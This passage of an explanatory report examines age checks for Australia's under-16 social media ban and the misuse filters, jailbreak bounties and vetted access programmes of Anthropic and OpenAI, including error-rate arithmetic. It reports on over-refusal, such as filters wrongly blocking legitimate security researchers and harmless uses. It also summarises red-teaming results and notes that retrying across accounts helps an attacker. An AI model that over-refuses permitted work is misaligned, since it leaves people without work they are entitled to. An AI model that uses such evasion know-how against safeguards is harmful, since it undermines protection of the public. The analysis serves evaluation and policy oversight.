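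A regulator learns more by finding children of known age and asking whether they still have working accounts. eSafety studied families three months into the ban and found that most under-16s who had accounts beforehand had kept them or made new ones. The main reason given was that platforms had not introduced effective age checks. The millions of removals would be good evidence of success only if few children had been able to keep or replace their accounts.

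### Proving a breach in court

eSafety warns that its findings from families are not a verdict on whether any platform broke the law. Platforms must take "reasonable steps", so the regulator has to prove more than that some children still have accounts. According to eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*, the evidence must show that a platform has not put appropriate systems and processes in place. The courts decide what is reasonable, taking into account the platform's service and what is technically feasible, as eSafety (2026) explained in its March update.

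eSafety had hoped to finish at least some of its investigations by mid-2026. In the regulator's *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*, the Commissioner said that platforms had made some improvements since March but that she had not yet reached a final decision. She said her office does not have "a fine-issuing button" and must prove systemic failure in court.

In October, the communications minister, Anika Wells, announced plans to take legal action over all five platforms, according to The News International's *Australia to sue 5 tech giants over under-16 social media ban* (2026). Hutchinson (2026), in *Australia prepares to sue social platforms over age violations*, also reports the plan and names Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, among the companies the government intends to sue.

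Courts can impose penalties of up to A$49.5 million. A bill announced in June would double the maximum to A$99 million and let eSafety demand board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*). A Senate committee backed the bill in August (So, 2026, *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority*).

The power to demand documents may matter more than the larger fine. A survey can show that many 15-year-olds still have accounts, but a platform can reply that it did everything it reasonably could. That defence is much harder to sustain if the platform's emails show that staff knew children were repeating the face check until they passed, and that managers decided not to limit attempts.

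## How AI misuse filters work and what their makers report

Age-check suppliers can send their software to NIST, which tests it on photographs the suppliers have never seen. But most published figures on AI misuse filters come from the companies that build them. The detailed figures Anthropic has published are easy to misread.

### From request to decision

Suppose a student asks Claude how a pesticide affects the nervous system. In the design that Sharma and colleagues published in January 2025, an input classifier first estimates how likely the question is to be harmful. If the estimate is above the threshold, the student gets a refusal. Otherwise the model begins its answer, and after each token (a word or part of a word), an output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If that estimate crosses the threshold, the answer stops mid-sentence.

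A single high score stops an answer, so a long answer is more likely to be wrongly blocked than a short one. Cunningham and colleagues later reduced this risk by averaging scores over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word would not block a harmless answer. They also replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which scores the question and answer together, because some text is recognisably dangerous only in context.

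A company can respond to a flag without refusing the request. With Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, requests on some topics go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The student still gets an answer, much as an adult rejected by a face check can still show a passport. A company can also have a person review the exchange, or suspend an account that keeps triggering the filter. The error rates below cover only the filter's decisions, not these later steps.

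### Training examples from a written policy

To train a filter, Sharma and colleagues start from a written policy, which they call a constitution, because a company can't wait for thousands of real requests for help with chemical weapons before training one. The constitution lists what the filter should allow, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and what it should stop, such as help with purifying restricted chemicals.

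The researchers give this policy to a language model that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. The model writes questions for every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers create more examples by translating and rephrasing these and adding known attack techniques, and they use a model to generate further attacks. They add harmless material from outside contractors, then train the classifier on all the labelled examples.

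If a new danger appears, the company can edit the policy and generate new examples. But any mistake in the policy carries over into the labels. If the policy forbids something that vaccine researchers need, a filter that blocks them is working as trained, and any test based on the same policy will count the block as correct.

### Sending doubtful cases to a costlier filter

These classifiers are themselves language models, so running them on every exchange takes substantial computing power. The more practical of the two versions that Sharma and colleagues describe added 23.7% to the computation needed to run Claude.

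A cascade reduces the computing needed. A classifier that uses little compute scores every exchange, and only those it scores as suspicious go on to a more accurate classifier that uses more. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring Google's AI models, traces the idea to a 2001 method for detecting objects in pictures. The paper also describes a proposal that adds human reviewers, who are the most expensive check.

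OpenAI uses a two-stage filter for biology, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The first stage only determines whether an exchange is about biology, whereas Anthropic's first stage checks for attempts to get dangerous information. OpenAI's first-stage task is easier, but it presumably results in many harmless exchanges, such as homework questions, being sent to the second stage.

The average cost of a cascade is

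*c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂,

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of the two stages and *e* is the share of exchanges that reach the second. In Anthropic's first cascade, the first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The average was therefore 0.33 + 0.1 × 1, or 43% of the cost of running the second classifier on everything.

Cunningham and colleagues then designed a system for real use whose first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model has already calculated while writing its answer. They estimate that a probe on one mid-sized model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with eight billion for a small separate classifier. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, so the average computation is about 5.5% of what running that classifier on everything would take, and an eighth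 of the average for the first cascade.

Out of 100,000 exchanges, the probe sends about 5,500 to the second stage, and the system refuses about 50. The probe raises about 109 false alarms for every refusal, which is tolerable because a false alarm uses little computing time and the user never notices it.

Missed attacks are more serious. The two stages' errors add up, as they do when a document check follows a face check. If each stage wrongly clears 5% of the dangerous exchanges that reach it, nearly 10% get through. The first stage's flagging threshold therefore has to be low, and in their first cascade, Cunningham and colleagues set it to flag the vast majority of examples from Anthropic's red-teaming.

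### The 2025 tests

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find faults). About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). The estimate may be too high because it relies partly on participants' own reports.

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets a model to answer the great majority of dangerous questions in a field. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model graded each answer against a list of points that an unrestricted model would cover.

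None of the 113 reports had half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers on all ten questions, but nine did on more than six. No report had full detail on more than five. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

This result was good for safety, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which would have made it useless as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built the more practical version and tested it differently.

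| | Prototype | Practical version |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Main test | About 183 people over some 4,720 hours | 5,681 automated attacks |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Over 95% stopped, compared with 14% without the filter |
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | About 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than without the filter |

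No single filter in the paper both withstood thousands of hours of attacks and refused only an extra 0.38% of traffic. The abstract distinguishes the two versions, but a hurried reader could easily miss the difference. The practical version also had an easier job because it covered only one of the four kinds of weapon. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved methods to all four, the filter refused about 1.74% of traffic, more than four times as much as the practical version.

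The 0.38% figure is uncertain because it comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations and represents about 19 extra refusals. The true figure could easily be anywhere from 0.2% to 0.6%. It is also an average across users, and the increase was more noticeable for people asking about chemistry.

The two tests used different definitions of a successful attack. Against the prototype, an answer counted if it reached half the score of an unrestricted model's answer. In the automated test, an answer counted if it covered a quarter of the topics, including at least two harmful ones, and a final grader agreed that it answered the question. The second definition is easier for an attacker to meet, so the attack success rate of just under 5% against the practical version would have been lower under the first.

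A test on a fixed set of attacks also needs a baseline, which is how often the same attacks succeed without the filter. On a sample of queries from the bounty, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against the prototype's two classifiers, 14% of the time against Claude with no filter, and 16% of the time against a model without safety training. The low rates without a filter show that many attacks in the sample were poor ones. The fall from 14% to 0.5% is still large, and it is a much better measure of the filter than a claim that it blocked 99.5% of attacks.

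Sharma and colleagues admit that the most successful participants mainly exploited weaknesses in the grading, so some high-scoring answers were probably less useful to a criminal than their scores suggest. But participants could collect their money once their answers reached half the detail, and they might have found stronger attacks if Anthropic had paid for them.

One reported attack at first looked completely successful, but it worked because of a mistake in how Anthropic had connected the filter to the model, and the company did not count it against the classifiers. That is fair in a paper about classifiers, but a regulator should count it, because an attacker can exploit any part of the system.

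In February 2025, Anthropic also opened a demonstration to the public. The 339 active participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with it, and four of them got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid them $55,000. The fact that a filter had withstood thousands of hours of attacks by one group therefore did not guarantee that it would withstand attacks by the next.

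### The 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs, again by paying people to attack them. They counted a bypass as high-risk if it obtained answers to more than five of eight target questions, each at least half as detailed as an unrestricted model's answer.

| Design | High-risk bypasses | Attempts | Bypasses per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Added computing cost (previous generation = 100) |
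|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| First cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest improvement is the reduction in computation. If the previous generation still added 23.7% to the computation needed to run Claude, the production system would add less than 1%.

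Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but they measured the previous generation at 0.073%, so the improvement is smaller than it seems. The production system also refused slightly more traffic than either of the two intermediate designs. They obtained the 0.05% by running the filter in the background on a month of real traffic and counting every exchange it would have refused, harmful or not.

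The evidence on bypasses is weaker still. The production system had the lowest rate, but that rate is based on a single bypass in 1,736 hours of red-teaming. If the system were no better than the previous generation and attempts were independent, it would do this well by chance about 15% of the time. The three newer designs together had eight bypasses in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation. A gap that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so the new approach as a whole probably helps. The comparison is rough, though, because the designs protected different versions of Claude and the researchers changed the questions and the payments partway through.

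The choice of attackers also affected the results. No participant in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the first cascade that drew out as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. If a bounty finds nothing, what a regulator can conclude depends on how many people tried and how skilled they were.

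A bypass doesn't always give an attacker the model's full ability. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two kinds of attack that could evade the older filter. Its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The gap between the two lower scores suggests that a better attack could preserve more of the model's ability.

They also used a fixed set of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, on which about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe alone. This test slightly favours the filter because Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the filter flagged the answer at any point, even if harmful text had already appeared. They acknowledge that this may understate the attacks' success rate. When they combined the probe with a separate classifier, they chose the weights that performed best on the test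 set. A fair test would have used new data, although equal weights did nearly as well.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic wrote the policy, set the questions, designed the grading and kept the traffic records. The machine-learning conference ICLR published the paper, but its reviewers presumably could not run the filter. The bounty participants were independent. Cunningham and colleagues also thank the British and American governments' AI testing bodies for attacking versions of the system, and a regulator would want those bodies' own counts from that testing.

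### Filters on the newest models

Fable 5's filters also cover cybersecurity, where the right response often depends on who is asking. Anthropic's framework for judging jailbreaks describes a class of "high-risk dual use" activities that includes breaking into a network to test its defences. Security professionals routinely do this with the owner's permission. A filter that has only the text of a request can't verify that permission, so Anthropic decided to block such requests on Fable 5 until it could better limit access to people it had reason to trust.

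At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The 5% figure is a hundred times the 0.05% in the 2026 paper, partly because it counts sessions, which can contain many requests. If each session had 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of triggering the filter, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. That is still about five times 0.05%, as one would expect from filters that cover more subjects and that Anthropic had tuned to be cautious.

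In August, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce wrongful blocks, according to Constantin (2026), *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The filter continued to stop riskier work in virology and toxicology. If the mix of requests stayed the same, about 85 of every 100 biology blocks before the change had stopped requests that Anthropic was later willing to allow. The figure doesn't show whether dangerous requests now get through more often. Measuring that would require running the same attacks on the old and new filters.

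Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, a safety report published in September, says the new model's filters produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. It defines false positives as uses "the classifier is not intended to block". If Anthropic meant to block a security professional's request, then blocking it doesn't count as a false positive, even if her work is legitimate. Anthropic says it will keep blocking some harmless uses to leave a wider safety margin. Because the false-positive rate covers only the filter's departures from Anthropic's policy, a regulator also needs to know how many legitimate users the policy itself shuts out.

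The evidence on attacks against Fable 5 is mixed. The cybersecurity news site SC Media summarises the results in the model's system card:

- A public bounty produced about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. It found no universal jailbreak and two that worked on particular, simpler tasks.
- A private bounty with 2,000 submissions found none.
- The testing company 10a Labs spent 20 hours trying to create ransomware using Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards, and failed.

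Yet Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from all its customers in June, soon after launch. According to 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI systems, a bypass published by a single researcher contributed to the withdrawal, and 0DIN already had 11 others. 0DIN profits when models seem insecure, and its count doesn't show how much harm each bypass could do. A company's report of no universal jailbreak and an outsider's report of 11 bypasses can both be true if they count different things. Anthropic's statement that it found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1 similarly depends on its threshold for "critical".

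Outsiders can run their own attacks on a released model. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. This set is far broader than Anthropic's eight or ten questions, and the developer did not choose it. But the overall attack success rate depends on the set's mix of categories, just as an age check's accuracy depends on the mix of ages. An outsider with ordinary access also cannot measure how often the filter blocks real customers.

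### The November 2026 pause

Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November 2026. Its public version has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and approved organisations can apply for a less restricted version of the same model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Three weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, until it could improve its misuse filters. He wrote that the filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the aim as keeping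 safety measures in step with development.

The same filter can be good enough for one model but not for the next. If a new model makes each successful misuse twice as likely to end in serious harm, the filter has to let through half as many dangerous requests to keep the risk the same. A regulator that set an error limit for filters, as it might for age checks, would therefore have to tighten it as models improve.

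Anthropic loses money by delaying a launch, so the pause is fairly good evidence that its own tests showed a real shortfall. But in his statement, Amodei didn't say how large the shortfall is or what error rate would end the pause. He also didn't say whether the filters miss too many attacks, block too many customers, or both. In September, the company had said it was working on both problems.

In his essay, Amodei also proposes laws that would require testing, auditing and outside evaluators embedded in AI companies. Anthropic has already given three organisations, METR, SecureBio and Accenture, what it calls "employee-like access" to its models, according to CyberScoop. Evaluators with this access could check whether the filters have improved enough for releases to resume, if Anthropic first writes down which tests the filters must pass and by how much.

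## How AI companies decide who gets riskier capabilities

Fable 5's filter uses only the text of a request, whereas an access gate depends on who is asking. A filter checks each request separately, but a gate usually checks a person once, so a mistake affects everything that person asks for afterwards.

### Age prediction in ChatGPT

Since August 2026, OpenAI has put users into a restricted version of ChatGPT if they give their age as 13 to 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The teen version limits graphic violence, sexual and romantic roleplay, dangerous viral challenges and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. It also encourages pupils who want a quick homework answer to work it out in steps.

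Besides the account's age and the hours when it is used, the software uses the age the user gave and the general topics they discuss. Its estimate can override the stated age. Each signal is weak on its own, since a teacher may ask about algebra homework in the afternoon just as her pupils do. The estimate can also change, and OpenAI warns that adults who have long used the ordinary version may be moved to the teen version and sent an email inviting them to prove their age.

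When the software is unsure, OpenAI applies the teen version. How unsure it should have to be depends on the harm each error does. Suppose that treating a child as an adult does *k* times as much harm as treating an adult as a child. OpenAI should then apply the teen version whenever the probability that the user is under 18 exceeds

1/(1 + *k*).

If *k* is nine, a 10% chance is enough.

Like the buffer in an age check, this gives users the system is unsure about the safer option until they provide more proof. But an adult whom a pornography site estimates to be 22 may see nothing until she shows her passport, while a ChatGPT user can carry on with most of what she was doing. Because a wrongful block harms the ChatGPT user less, OpenAI can be more cautious than a pornography site.

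Caution helps only if the teen version protects the children who use it. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes tests by the American charity Common Sense Media. Some protections worked, but a tester posing as a 13-year-old discussed self-harm for 15 minutes on an account linked to a parent's, and the parent got no alert. Other tests lasted up to an hour and also produced no alert.

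OpenAI objected that the link to a parent's account takes several hours to activate, according to the Korean news report by 송 (2026), *오픈AI 청소년용 챗GPT, 성적 역할극은 막았지만 부모 알림은 거의 울리지 않았다*. If the testers began soon after linking the accounts, the alerts might work better in normal use. Repeating the tests a few days after linking would show whether they do. Fowler wants OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it fixes the faults, but adults whom the software mistook for minors might then lose ChatGPT altogether, so wrongful blocks would matter much more.

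### How often the age gate is wrong

OpenAI's help page says age prediction "is not perfect" but gives no error rates. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the system had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults, and that about 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week.

Multiplying the two gives 12 million children in the adult version, but the real number may be lower because OpenAI doesn't need to estimate the age of children who give it truthfully. If half of all the children do, and the 12% holds for the rest, about six million get the adult version. The 12% is an average over minors of different ages, so the rate for 17-year-olds is probably much higher.

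To judge whether OpenAI has set its threshold well, a regulator would also need to know what share of adults are placed in the teen version. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints from such adults, but a regulator can't calculate that share from complaints alone.

The acceptable error rate for an age check depends on what the check restricts. Letting a 15-year-old into OpenAI's current adult version is bad, but it would be worse if that version allowed erotic chats. OpenAI planned an adult mode that would allow them, and its own wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed it in January, partly because they expected minors to get in. In March, OpenAI postponed the launch indefinitely.

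Other chatbot companies are adding age gates too. Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbots on Character.AI, told Australia's eSafety Commissioner that it had made or planned improvements including age assurance, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Australia*. eSafety would also need the company's error rates to judge whether the age checks work.

### A selfie that ends the checking

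OpenAI uses an outside company, Persona, to check adults' selfies or identity documents. In Italy, Persona may ask for both. In January, OpenAI promised that adults wrongly placed in the teen version would "always have a fast, simple way" to regain full access. By November, it warned on its help page that verification was not available to every account. Adults moved to the teen version by a new age estimate can verify at any time, but those who started there may not be able to.

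Once someone passes the age check, OpenAI stops predicting the account user's age, so that adults aren't repeatedly mistaken for minors. But it also won't make another prediction if a 15-year-old has her older brother pose for the selfie or borrows a verified parent's account, even if all her conversations are about her GCSEs.

OpenAI could keep estimating the age of verified accounts and ask for another selfie when there was very strong evidence that the user was a child. But adults can now stop OpenAI from analysing their activity to guess their age by verifying it, and continued estimates would remove that choice. To opt out, they already have to show Persona their face or a document. Persona deletes the images within seven days, which reduces the risk of a leak but doesn't remove it.

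### What regulators have done about chatbots

Several American states have gone to court. In a suit filed in June, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, alleged that the free version of ChatGPT "has no gatekeeping or age verification mechanism", TechCentral.ie reports. Most people can start using ChatGPT without proving their age, but the allegation omits its age prediction system. OpenAI cited that system in its defence when news emerged that several states were investigating the company, according to Fortune (2026).

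Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. They allege, among much else, that it collects children's data without taking appropriate steps to find out who is a child (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). OpenAI's unpublished error rates would be useful evidence on whether its steps were appropriate.

The Star's *Exclusive-Australia says it may go after app stores, search engines* (2026) reports that AI services in Australia have had to keep pornography, extreme violence and material on self-harm and eating disorders from under-18s since 9 March, or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. AAP, an Australian news agency, reports that lower-risk services such as ChatGPT need built-in safeguards but not age verification, while chatbots that advertise sexual conversations must check ages. These reports are compatible because a chatbot needs to know which users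 are under 18 only if it offers this material to adults.

Melanie Dawes, chief executive of Britain's Ofcom, says OpenAI accepts that the Online Safety Act applies to ChatGPT, according to Biometric Update. Ofcom already doubts that age inference finds enough children on social media, so it has reason to ask OpenAI for evidence. The Act's duty on companies that publish their own pornography may not cover ChatGPT's adult mode, because it excludes text-only material and OpenAI planned to start the mode with text alone.

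### Vetting security researchers

Anthropic and OpenAI also run programmes that give approved people more help with cybersecurity. The table summarises the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, and in OpenAI's help page for its equivalent, Daybreak Trusted Access.

| Level of access | Who can apply | What the company checks or requires | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
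| Anthropic, Defense | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business details, a description of the work, account security | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that a flaw is real |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Evidence of professional testing, tighter security, staff background checks | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authority to test critical systems; a review with the US government | Tests on systems such as power grids and bank transfers |
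| OpenAI, Blue | Adults and organisations | Identity or organisation, intended use | Fewer refusals on some models, for defensive work |
| OpenAI, Red | Organisations | The organisation, its skills and its intended use | Fewer refusals on newer models, and some specialist cyber models |

Anthropic gives approved individuals its newest Mythos model, the less restricted version of Fable, but not for offensive work. OpenAI also limits approved individuals' access by model. Someone with individual Blue access gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but the standard safeguards still apply on GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's flagship.

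Approval never removes every safeguard. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data at every level, and it warns in an approval email (Anthropic, 2026) that its filters will still block ransomware development. The programme also leaves the biology filter unchanged, so a vetted security tester who asks about a dangerous virus is as likely as anyone else to be refused.

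A company would need different evidence to decide who gets riskier biology capabilities, because a dangerous virus isn't made safe by anyone's permission, the way a break-in test is made legitimate by the owner's. The company would probably have to look at a researcher's laboratory and its biosafety approvals, and then decide which questions the researcher's work justifies.

### When the wrong person gets in

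Suppose a criminal asks for help with 20 attacks a day. A filter that stops 95% of them lets through one a day. If the company mistakenly approves him for a level that allows all 20, he gets 1,200 answers in 60 days. The harm from wrongful approvals is roughly

*m* × *r* × *t*,

where *m* is the number of malicious users approved, *r* is how many harmful answers each gets per day and *t* is how many days pass before the company withdraws access. Halving *t* helps as much as halving *m*, so a company should watch what people do after it approves them.

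Anthropic generally requires members of its programme to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. It also restricts the programme on Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, because Bedrock doesn't yet allow people to review conversations that automated systems flag.

One approval can cover many people. On Anthropic's Team plan, Defense Access extends to every user in the organisation, so a dishonest employee in marketing gets it without applying. Anthropic asks organisations that want Red Team Access to attest that they carry out background checks, so the safeguard depends partly on how well each employer does them.

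A thief can also take over an approved account. To prevent this, OpenAI requires individuals in Daybreak to have a hardware security key, a small device holding a login secret that nobody can copy to another machine. A thief then can't log in with a stolen password alone. If a user turns off the required protection, OpenAI may withdraw access and make them verify their identity again.

Anthropic has required organisations with Defense Access to replace their API keys, the codes that let programs log in, at least every seven days. A seven-day key stolen at a random moment will work for another three and a half days on average. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will no longer allow static or long-lived keys at this level. These rules do little to stop an approved researcher from letting a friend use the account.

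### When a legitimate researcher stays out

A skilled researcher can fail these checks without having done anything wrong. Individuals can't apply to either company for the levels meant for offensive testing. A small testing firm without an industry credential must show Anthropic at least a year of registration, two certified testers, public information about its services and evidence of recent work.

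Access also depends on documents and location. Anthropic asks individuals for a physical identity document, and OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Individuals also need a paid OpenAI plan and a suitable hardware key. The plan and key are affordable for a consultant in London but may be expensive for a student in a poorer country who finds flaws in open-source software.

A wrongful block may last only a short time. A researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) was blocked on Claude in the morning and had Anthropic's approval by the afternoon. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though it warns that Red Team reviews are taking longer. Applicants who qualify for a lower level can use it while they wait. As with the teen version of ChatGPT, people whose eligibility is uncertain get something safer in the meantime, but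 a team that needs to test an attack today still can't do so.

Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. Approved users can also report individual blocks they believe are mistakes, and its staff review them. These reviews are useful because a filter can still wrongly block someone who deserves access.

OpenAI gives rejected applicants less help. Some can repeat the identity check, but support staff can't overrule a failed result or give details of the checks behind it. Somebody who failed because of a blurred photograph may not know what to fix. OpenAI has also admitted a technical fault in its verification process. It removed access from the affected individual accounts, apologised and told their owners to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. Its help page doesn't give the number of accounts or explain the fault.

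Companies can also wrongly ban a researcher's whole account. OpenAI banned one researcher's account for "Cyber Abuse" over reverse engineering (working out how finished software operates), according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026). Eleven days later, it restored the account and apologized, saying it had never prohibited reverse engineering. A ban that long can cut researchers off from their files and conversations in the middle of a project.

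Such cases show that mistakes happen but not how often. The companies' programme pages describe in detail how to apply but don't give the number of applicants refused, approvals withdrawn for abuse or appeals upheld, so outsiders can't calculate either error rate from them.

### Are the gates worth it?

The companies' best argument for vetting users is that it can reduce both errors, blocking legitimate requests and allowing harmful ones. Without vetting, a company must use one filter setting for everybody, and a setting that helps a hospital's security team also helps whoever is attacking the hospital. If the company knows who is asking, it can be strict with strangers and lenient with people it has vetted. OpenAI describes its programme as a framework based on identity and trust. Anthropic says in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that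 it began in April with a small group of organisations and planned to admit more.

Security firms argue that criminals don't face the same restrictions when they use AI to look for weaknesses, SecurityBrief reports. Mark Lambert of ArmorCode, a security company with access to Anthropic's programme, says attackers "have never waited for permission to use powerful AI". This is a good reason to approve defenders quickly. It also suggests that access restrictions mostly delay honest people if criminals can get equally good help elsewhere. The argument is weaker for a model that is much better at hacking than anything criminals can get.

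Loss of privacy is more serious for security researchers than for most ChatGPT users. Researchers attach their legal names to sensitive work, and the conversations Anthropic keeps may describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Anyone who stole those records could use these flaws to break into other people's systems. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control, but had not made this generally available by October.

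The gates also give a few companies, and sometimes the US government, a lot of power over who can defend themselves. Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies. It reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government, so a European electricity company that wanted this access to test its own grid would depend partly on officials in Washington. In June, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to close two models to users abroad on national security grounds, according to Fortune. Foreign defenders would be unwise to rely entirely on this access, because the US government could end it.

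## How rare misuse and repeated attempts change the arithmetic

Perhaps one visitor in 20 to a pornography site is a child. Requests for help with a biological weapon surely make up a far smaller share of requests to an AI model. A misuse filter that looks excellent by age-check standards can therefore be wrong nearly every time it blocks someone, and may still not stop an attacker who keeps trying.

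### Why most blocks are mistakes

Suppose one request in 100,000 is dangerous, and a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests and 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of ten million requests, 100 are dangerous. The filter blocks 99 of these, but it also blocks about 10,000 harmless requests, so only about 1% of the requests it blocks are dangerous.

If *b* is again the base rate, and *p* and *q* are the rates of wrongful passes and wrongful blocks, the share of blocks that are right is

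*b*(1 − *p*) / (*b*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *b*)*q*).

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for software that monitors AI models, uses this formula to estimate how a monitor would perform at a realistic base rate. The table applies the same formula to the imaginary filter.

| Share of requests that are dangerous | Blocks per ten million requests | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 108,900 | 91% |
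| 1 in 1,000 | 19,890 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,989 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,099 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,010 | 0.1% |

Companies rarely know the base rate precisely, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting the share of correct interventions for a range of plausible base rates.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent crime, works out how good a classifier must be for at least half of its flags to be right. The share of bad cases it flags, divided by the share of innocent cases it flags, must be at least (1 − *b*)/*b*, where *b* is the base rate. At a base rate of one in 100,000, the ratio must be at least 99,999. The imaginary filter's ratio is 990. To reach the threshold without missing any more attacks, it would have to cut its wrongful blocks from one in 1,000 harmless requests to about one in 100,000.

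The filter may still be worth having. A customer who sends 1,000 harmless requests a year would be blocked about once, and would lose little if a weaker model answered instead. But a company that reported people to the police after one block would report an innocent person 99% of the time.

Human review takes a lot of time when misuse is this rare. If each block took five minutes to review, the 10,099 blocks would take about 840 hours, or 21 people working for a week. If every block were appealed, a reviewer who approved every appeal would be right 99% of the time but would let through every dangerous request the filter had caught.

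Published appeal figures are a poor measure of how often a filter is wrong. Anthropic banned about 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. It received 52,000 appeals in that period and overturned 1,700 bans, about 3% of the number of appeals. But Anthropic also bans people for breaking its terms of service or signing up from an unsupported country, so many of these bans may not have involved a misuse filter.

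The one request that the filter wrongly allowed is even harder to find, because it is among nearly ten million that the filter let through. An auditor who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 0.1% chance of seeing it. A regulator can recruit 3,000 17-year-olds to test an age check, but it can't collect 3,000 real attackers from a filter's traffic, so it has to rely on people who pretend to be attackers.

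A company can reduce wrongful blocks by using its strictest filter only on subjects where dangerous requests occur. Suppose all 100 dangerous requests concern advanced virology, which makes up 1% of traffic. If the filter checks only those 100,000 requests, it wrongly blocks about 100 instead of 10,000, and about half of its blocks are correct. This estimate is optimistic. The filter would probably wrongly block more than 0.1% of harmless virology requests, because they look more like dangerous ones than questions about cooking do.

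### Trying again

Repeated tries help an attacker get past a misuse filter, just as they help a child get past an age check. If a dangerous request has an independent 1% chance of getting through on each try, it has a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 100 tries. Closing the account after five blocks cuts this to about 5%. But an attacker with 20 accounts has 100 tries again, which raises the chance back to 63%.

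The value of closing accounts therefore depends on how hard they are to replace. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) suggests measuring this in time. While testers attack the filter, the company leaves their accounts open but adds a penalty to their recorded time for each ban it would have issued. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account. If it takes three hours, the attacker in the example would spend an average of about 58 hours on replacement accounts before succeeding. If a new email address is enough, he might spend less than an hour.

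Closing accounts after five blocks also hurts honest customers. If the filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless requests at random, a customer who sends 1,000 a year has about a 0.4% chance of being blocked at least five times that year. For a toxicologist who sends as many requests but sets off the filter 1% of the time, the chance is about 97%.

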